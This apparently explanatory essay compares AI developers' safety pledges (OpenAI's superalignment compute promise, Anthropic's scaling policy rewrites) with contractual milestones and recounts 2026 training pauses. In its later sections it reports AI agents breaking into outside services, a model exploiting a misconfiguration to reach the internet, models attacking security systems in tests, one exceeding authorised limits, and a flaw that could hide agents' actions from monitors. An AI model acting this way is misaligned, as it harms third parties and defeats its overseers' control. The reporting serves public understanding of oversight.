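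Sellers can now often get a clause like the one that helped Auris. Of the 19 CVR agreements in Gibson Dunn's sample, ten required the buyer to ignore the milestone payment when deciding how much effort to make, while three required no effort at all. Bargaining power seems to explain part of the difference. Buyers that had to ignore the payment typically paid 86 per cent above the target's earlier share price, compared with 41 per cent where the clause favoured the buyer. But the premium in the three deals with no efforts clause was in between, at 68 per cent, and with so few agreements the pattern could easily be chance.

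### How often earn-outs pay

The best-known figures on payouts come from SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents the former shareholders of private companies that have been sold. In a 2023 study of deals outside the life sciences, it found that earn-outs had paid about 21 cents for each dollar sellers could have received. The firm draws on deals it handles, so its sample may not be typical, and drug milestones may pay at a different rate.

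Payouts can be low even if most buyers are honest. The two sides choose an earn-out because they disagree about how well the business will do, and sellers are often too hopeful. Some buyers will have withheld money or staff from a product, but counting payments doesn't distinguish those cases from ordinary commercial failure. A seller can still use the figure to compare offers. At 21 cents on the dollar, a promise of $100 later is worth less than $25 in cash today.

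## OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made its best-known safety promise in a blog post, *Introducing Superalignment*. Unlike the promise to Celgene's former shareholders, it had no contract, trustee or court behind it. The post announced a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem, which it hoped to solve in that time.

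OpenAI promised a continuing share of its resources, and was both giver and funder. It would give up capability only as it moved chips to safety research, not on the day of the announcement, so it would lose nothing if it never moved them.

The researchers also had their work to trade. Leike later told the New Yorker that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool". Anyone who joined or stayed because of it was working before the computing power arrived, and could respond to a broken promise only by leaving.

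### What a fifth of the chips costs

If a developer's compute doubles every year and it permanently sets aside a share s for safety, its next model arrives log₂(1/(1 − s)) years later, which is the time growth takes to replace the reserved compute. Reserving a fifth delays the model by 0.32 years, or nearly four months. Reserving a tenth delays it by about eight weeks, and a twentieth by about four.

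Four months is a long time if American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says. The actual delay could be shorter, because the formula treats compute as the only limit on progress and because some safety research also improves the product. For example, OpenAI's earlier alignment team worked on training models with human feedback, which makes them more useful to customers. But the delay could also be longer, because chips that serve customers earn money to buy next year's chips, and a large reserve could therefore slow the growth of computing power.

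Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount" in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

### How much did OpenAI promise?

News reports differed on the amount from the start. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post described it as 20 per cent of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had ordered but not yet received.

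The team didn't know what the promise meant either. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites a source who said nobody had explained whether it meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

The table shows how much these readings differ. It assumes that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the year from July 2023 and that its compute doubled every year. A unit is a fixed amount of computing power, available for a year. The percentages are shares of the company's total compute in the given year.

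| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 stock, every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20% of the 2023 stock in total, mostly in year 4 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.3%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 |
| 20% of the growing stock | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 |

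By year 4, safety research gets 32 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the steady 5 per cent. If the stock of compute tripled every year instead of doubling, 20 per cent of the 2023 stock would be only 0.7 per cent of the total by year 4.

The words "secured to date" count against reading the promise as a share of OpenAI's growing stock of computing power, although many people understood it that way. The wording also leaves unclear whether OpenAI meant to reserve a fifth of its 2023 chips for the full four years or to use a quarter of that amount each year.

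### Refused requests and the end of the team

About half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 stock of computing power. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's was far smaller than the promise implied. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

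The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of compute blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023. That month OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to get it more chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the promise was already failing while Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, was on the company's board.

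Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. OpenAI then disbanded the team, ten months into its planned four years, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a more precise estimate in the New Yorker, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually got 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute. A researcher added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. Team members believed the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

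Even if OpenAI's stock of compute had already doubled by May 2024, a steady 5 per cent of the 2023 stock would have been 2.5 per cent of the total. The team therefore seems to have received less than it would have under every reading in the table except the one that leaves most of the compute until the end. Farrow and Marantz may have spoken to some of the same people as Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent.

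### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to put 20 per cent of its computing resources into safety research. The company replied that it had committed at least 20 per cent of the compute it "had secured" to AI safety over several years. It said it had always intended this for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was keeping the commitment.

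OpenAI had some grounds for this answer. In the 2023 post, it called the new team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute. The estimate of 1 to 2 per cent covers only the Superalignment team, so it doesn't show how much compute OpenAI gave to alignment in total.

But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and "AI safety" is much broader. In the same post, it had described the new team's research as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. If the commitment covers all safety work, OpenAI can count testing toward it that it would have had to do anyway before selling a product.

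OpenAI's answer to the senators, that it was keeping the promise, also conflicts with a report in the New Yorker. According to the magazine, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

Thezvi calls the promise "massively broken". OpenAI certainly broke it as the team understood it. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has broken the literal terms, because the promise covers four years, ending in July 2027, and OpenAI never said when the compute would arrive.

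### What the promise lacked

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to deliver most of the compute late. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute, which would require more chips in year 4 than in year 1. But without a published schedule, nobody could tell whether OpenAI planned to deliver late or had decided not to deliver. A schedule with even a small amount due each quarter would have exposed the shortfall before the end of 2023.

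OpenAI also did not publish how it would measure the computing power it had promised. A thousand old chips do far less work than a thousand new ones, so a count of chips would have overstated the allocation of a team given old ones. The company would also have needed to define which research counted towards the promise, and whether idle chips reserved for safety counted.

Nobody outside OpenAI had the job of checking whether the team received the promised computing power, even though the company accepted an outside standard for the team's research. In a footnote to the 2023 post, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had done so.

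Finally, nobody had a right to hold OpenAI to its promise. Managers could refuse the researchers' requests for chips, and the senators could ask questions but had no claim to the compute. The people who knew most also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Kahn reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

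According to the New Yorker, Altman talked about endowing a prize before he came to favour an in-house team in the spring of 2023. Money in a separate prize fund would have been harder to take back than chips allocated in a quarterly budget.

### The 5 to 10 per cent that moved in 2026

OpenAI made a new claim about its compute after an embarrassing summer. In July 2026 its agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. According to the New York Times, employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its models during training.

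On 30 September MIT Technology Review published an interview with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Chen said the company had moved 5 to 10 per cent of its computing resources from training new models to safety work, "especially monitoring", according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), a column on the news site Newsroom America. Specialised language models now monitor the written reasoning of models in training, and human reviewers examine whatever they flag.

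Chen was describing an increase, so the total share for safety could be higher than the figure he gave. If safety work already had 2 per cent, it would now have 7 to 12 per cent. It is also unclear whether his total includes the chips that serve customers, and how much of the transferred compute goes to research. In a second *Media Monitor* (2026) summary, the compute goes to safety work "including monitoring", which leaves more room for other projects.

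The difference matters because monitoring alone can use a great deal of compute. In August OpenAI said its new monitoring required about 20 per cent more compute, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If every 100 units of monitored work needs another 20 for the monitors, monitoring between a quarter and a half of OpenAI's total compute would use up the entire 5 to 10 per cent. That would make the company's current work safer, but leave nothing from the transfer for the long-term research OpenAI promised in 2023.

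Chips taken away from a risky model do not automatically go to safety research either. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, GPU allocation to models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent within a week. Increased use by other classes of model offset about 85 per cent of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The figures are broken down by class of model, so some of the chips may still have gone to safety work.

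Chen's figure is surprisingly large compared with the 2023 promise. September 2026 falls in year 4, when OpenAI would have 800 units in the example above. Chen's 5 to 10 per cent would be 40 to 80 units a year, compared with the 20 a year that a fixed fifth of the 2023 stock would require. At that rate, OpenAI could supply the 20 units required by the smallest reading of the promise in three to six months, provided that monitoring counts as alignment research. Growth has made the old promise easy to keep, but the compute would arrive more than two years after the team had gone, and too late for much of the research meant to produce a solution by 2027.

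Chen also set a limit on how much capability OpenAI would give up. He said the company would not take itself far off the frontier and called doing so a "horrible strategy". By the earlier formula, moving 5 to 10 per cent of compute delays capability work by four to eight weeks.

The 5 to 10 per cent is OpenAI's own figure, and no outside examiner appears to have confirmed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a system of safety reviews for the company's models. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company, may oversee them. When the New Yorker examined the foundation's board in spring 2026, all but one of its members also sat on the board of the company they were overseeing.

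## Anthropic's promise to pause until safeguards were ready

In September 2023, two months after OpenAI promised a fifth of its chips to safety research, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging to stop training or releasing more powerful models if the safeguards for them were not ready. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

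The promise was an if-then commitment, so Anthropic would give up capability only later, and only if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic was responsible for both giving up the capability and funding the safety work, and it also judged whether its models had become dangerous enough for the promise to apply.

### How the pause would have worked

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 required stricter safeguards than ASL-2 and was meant for more capable models, such as those that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic would test its models at regular intervals, and if one crossed a capability threshold, the company needed the matching safeguards before continuing.

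Suppose a model reaches the threshold in March. Anthropic loses no time if the safeguards are ready in February, but it pauses for three months if they are not ready until June. Each month the safeguards are late delays capability work by a month, so even a manager who cares only about the next product has a reason to fund safety. OpenAI's promise did not tie training to safety work in this way, so the company could refuse its safety team's requests for chips and keep training.

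In explaining its 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the pledge with speeding up its safety work. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It began using the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. But Anthropic is assessing its own policy, and it might have built the classifiers without the pledge.

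Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not tell what safeguards would suit models several generations away. It promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below, but dropped that promise in March 2025.

### Seven revisions and their timing

By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4. The table leaves out version 3.2, which changed only who oversees the company's risk reports.

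| Version | In force from | Main change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three, with no fixed safety margin below a threshold | Anthropic had finished its last tests three days late, and some did not establish the margin |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Anthropic began using ASL-3 in May |
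| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Anthropic began using ASL-3 later that month |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported growing difficulty in ruling out a threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | The AI research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had found the earlier wording unclear |
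| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, based on whether a model can replace scarce experts | |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | The AI research threshold requires signs that progress will accelerate further | An outside reviewer later thought Anthropic might have crossed it by 15 July |

Some of these changes have good explanations. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests, and a three-day delay harmed nobody. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. The new weapons threshold is stricter in that a model must now be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. But the weapon need only threaten harm comparable to Covid-19, while version 3.0 required far more.

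Still, Anthropic relaxed several terms just as they were about to matter. The timing alone doesn't show whether it acted in good faith. An honest company might revise its policy then because it learns most about a safeguard when it has to build it, but a company that wanted to avoid the burden would revise it then too.

### What replaced the pause in version 3.0

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it wanted. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

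Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect two weeks later, is a complete rewrite. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now in the industry list, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

The difference is largest for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong case on three points:

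- Even the best-resourced states are unlikely to steal the model's weights or misuse the model.
- No insider, including the chief executive, can use it to cause a catastrophe.
- The model itself is unlikely to cause one on its own initiative.

Anthropic's own plan is a list of activities. The company plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, test its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding *jailbreaks*, ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. It could do all of this and continue training without having shown that a hostile state couldn't steal its weights.

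Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dates for some of this work. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public targets, "not hard commitments", and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. One goal was to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists it as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal covered only the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic both set it and judged the result.

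The company must also publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

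Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold, and the public version omits too much for an outsider to judge the risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything and may publish their criticism, but they can't stop a training run. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewer. In July, Anthropic narrowed internal access to the full report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

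All of this remains voluntary. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's AI safety law, SB 53. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company wrote one document for the law and another "for real".

### What Anthropic still promises about its rivals

Appendix A of the policy contains the only remaining promises to delay development. The wording of the three commitments did not change between version 3.0 and version 3.4.

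| Situation | What Anthropic must conclude | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Its competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay development and deployment until it can |
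| One competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

None of these requires a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely situation. American developers are so close together that Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a lasting lead. And the promise to delay when rivals are careful does not apply if even one competitor is careless. If each of four competitors independently has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, all four will meet it only about 41 per cent of the time.

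Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. It has promised to use its best judgement when in doubt, but it has not promised to delay.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added a reassurance, also in version 3.4 (2026), that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Outsiders learn something about the company's intentions from this, but it would have been free to pause anyway.

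The earlier promise also had an exception. A footnote in the 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Otherwise Anthropic had to pause, whereas now it may continue unless it has a clear lead or all its relevant rivals are careful.

### Pause clauses at other companies

Few other developers had made firmer promises. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, including Anthropic's before the rewrite. Their 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people, covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52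 per cent. Nearly all the frameworks failed to specify which capabilities would make the company pause development.

The frameworks that did mention stopping used different triggers. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model at its "critical" level of capability until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it could lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if the company couldn't reduce the risk. Microsoft made a broader promise to pause development and deployment whenever it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. It didn't tie this promise to a particular capability, which leaves the trigger almost entirely to its own judgement.

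Anthropic has withdrawn the general pause clause that was in force when SaferAI scored its framework in 2025. That score is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do now if its safeguards were late.

### The threshold arrives

The change began to matter within nine months. Anthropic meets its AI research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress.

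Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Two years' progress in one would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The new pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

In version 3.4 Anthropic narrowed the meaning further. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace, perhaps because chips ran short, but research done by AI kept it at the old pace. Anthropic would not count this as a doubling, because the threshold is meant to catch AI improving itself at an ever faster rate, and nothing here suggests that progress will keep accelerating. But half of all progress would then depend on AI's work, so anyone worried about human oversight has reason to care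 about this case too.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the example above, that factor would give a 76-fold gain instead of 81-fold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

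This is a good argument for outside review, because the public would not otherwise have known how close the figure was. But Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, so METR could not publish them, and those forecasts soon became decisive.

On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In an assessment dated the day before, it had concluded with some uncertainty that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. That is sensible, since waiting for proof would mean acting after the acceleration had begun. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind or when it expected them.

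The old promise barred Anthropic from training or releasing a model with catastrophic potential without adequate safeguards. Under the new one, meeting the threshold triggers the company's security and monitoring plans but not an automatic pause. The two delay clauses in Appendix A might apply if Anthropic will "imminently" develop a highly capable model, but only if the conditions about its competitors also hold. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

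### Should Anthropic have kept the promise?

Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It conceded in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

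Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies end, stronger models are available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite this uncertainty, which was feasible because it could build the safeguards that ASL-3 required. At a higher level, the same caution might have meant a pause with no foreseeable end.

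RAND, an American research organisation, has described a security standard for stopping top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking agencies. It says meeting that standard is "currently not possible" and thinks developers will probably need government help. A company that promised to pause until it had such security would be promising to pause for as long as governments chose not to help. Fear for its reputation might make it wait longer than it otherwise would, but not indefinitely.

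Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. Admitting that it couldn't keep the promise was better than pretending to keep it. But Anthropic says it expects to complete its own safety plans regardless of what competitors do, so it could have kept a narrower promise. For example, it could have promised not to train beyond the threshold until its central logs were working, and left only the safeguards it couldn't build alone to depend on others. This would have kept some of the pressure that it credits with producing the ASL-3 classifiers.

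The main objection to the rewrite is that other companies have little reason to hold back because of a promise that Anthropic changed once it began to bind. Anthropic had hoped that rivals would copy its rules, but a rival deciding whether to copy a burdensome one now knows that Anthropic withdrew its own. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be impossible for one company, and hoped that governments would act by the time it needed them to. It later learned that they had been slow to act. The rewrite is therefore partly a response to new information, unlike the broken promises in Kydland and Prescott's model, but Anthropic had already foreseen the risk.

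The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned pause among the choices that he thought cast doubt on what kind of company Anthropic is. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied with his own list, which included Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model and its support for California's safety law. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal. They are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put safety ahead of money, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down needs to know whether it will do so again.

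Amodei thinks good practice can also spread through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This may well work for practices such as a better test or a more candid risk report. It seems less likely to persuade a company to give up months of progress, because that would hurt the company far more than losing a few candidates.

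Amodei promised to stop if he lost faith in safe development, but Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why the company would recognise the danger and then act on it. After reading the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own. A six-week training delay followed a month later. Amodei called it a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

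## The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped and restarted training several times in 2026 before Anthropic announced its own delay. These pauses are conditional trades in the strict sense, in which the same company gives up training time and funds the safety work. Its staff are supposed to use the time to make the next models safer, and the company can restart training once it decides they have done enough.

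Most of OpenAI's pauses affected *reinforcement learning* (RL), the kind of post-training in which a developer rewards a model for good results.

| Pause | What the developer gave up | How long | What the time was for | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack in July | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring | OpenAI resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
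| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Longer than the two-week pause | Tests of the models' behaviour and of the safeguards | OpenAI had new safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | Finding and closing escape routes | OpenAI had made repairs and improved its monitoring |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Protecting the model's weights and improving alignment | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

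The companies made all these decisions themselves. OpenAI told the US government in August that it would delay its Astra model, but a White House official said it had done so voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### OpenAI's summer pauses

Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week RL pause on 18 August, describing it in the past tense.

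During the pause, OpenAI engineers isolated risky jobs from the internet and from one another, and extended monitoring to all RL training and tests in which the stronger models use tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity while it runs and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which page the safety, security and research teams if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI set no comparable test for resuming training as a whole.

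A pause can also delay the safety research it is meant to help, because that research needs the same models. OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment jobs to the new secure systems first, while many other Astra jobs waited.

OpenAI said the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Nobody outside the company can quantify that cost. Smaller-scale training continued, and when OpenAI cut chip use for Astra-class models in August, chip use for other models rose by most of the same amount.

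OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. On 18 August it said it would first use smaller runs to assess the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that new safety and security requirements were in place, but not how much evidence of alignment the company had required for that run.

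OpenAI did have some evidence about Astra from a test based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI published no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met a standard it had set beforehand or decided that it had waited long enough.

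The summer pauses also tested OpenAI's if-then commitment to halt development of a model at its "critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that level in hacking, and it slowed work without waiting for proof. This was sensible, since a model can do damage before anyone finishes testing it. But by the time OpenAI formally placed Astra at the critical level on 1 September, it had already judged its safeguards good enough to proceed and had restarted the large run four days earlier.

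### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company stopped the affected run. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI had therefore resumed its most ambitious training while at least one route to the internet was still open. The incident doesn't prove that the August requirements were too weak, because the faulty configuration may have been unrelated to the large run.

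OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and used them to move between systems and reach the live internet. Engineers made repairs and tightened the network restrictions. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

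The company cited the tests, the repairs, and improvements to its monitoring and shutdown systems as its grounds. It said the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. This claim is modest because it doesn't rule out routes that are hard to exploit or easy to detect.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, had described flaws that a pilot review found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. One flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

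The pause did produce something useful to others. OpenAI's agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool built into much popular web software. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Before training resumed, OpenAI also shelved the next version of Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in September 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against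 unauthorised behaviour. That balance is a matter of judgement, so outsiders have no specific result to wait for.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it respected such limits. Good results for one version evidently didn't guarantee good results for the next, which is a reason to repeat the tests after every large training run.

A developer that shelves a release loses sales but still has the model. Unless it also restricts internal use, its researchers can use the model to help build a successor.

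### Anthropic's delay and its prospectus

In August, Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of that month, it had nonetheless halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the same post, which Fortune quoted, Anthropic said some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing.

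Anthropic is taking other safety and security measures alongside the training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, RL and running models. More than 100 others are now joining them, including some of its senior technical team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues that it found in its internal systems. It is replacing some outside software with its own. Before adopting a major new training method, it now assesses whether the method would make models harder to monitor.

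Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, the Associated Press reported (via WPXI). The company has also paused the general release of some new advanced models but kept updating its Mythos and Fable models through the autumn, Scripps News reported.

Before the essay appeared, Anthropic reportedly disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. Anthropic said it did this to better protect the model's weights from theft. The disclosure reportedly appeared among the risks to the business, with a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to its competitors.

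The two accounts are compatible, since six weeks is more than a month, but Amodei's essay gave alignment as a second purpose. The prospectus is the better evidence that Anthropic changed its plans, because American law makes companies liable for material false statements in such documents. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because a company can truthfully report a delay whether it wanted better security, needed the chips for something else or was not ready to train.

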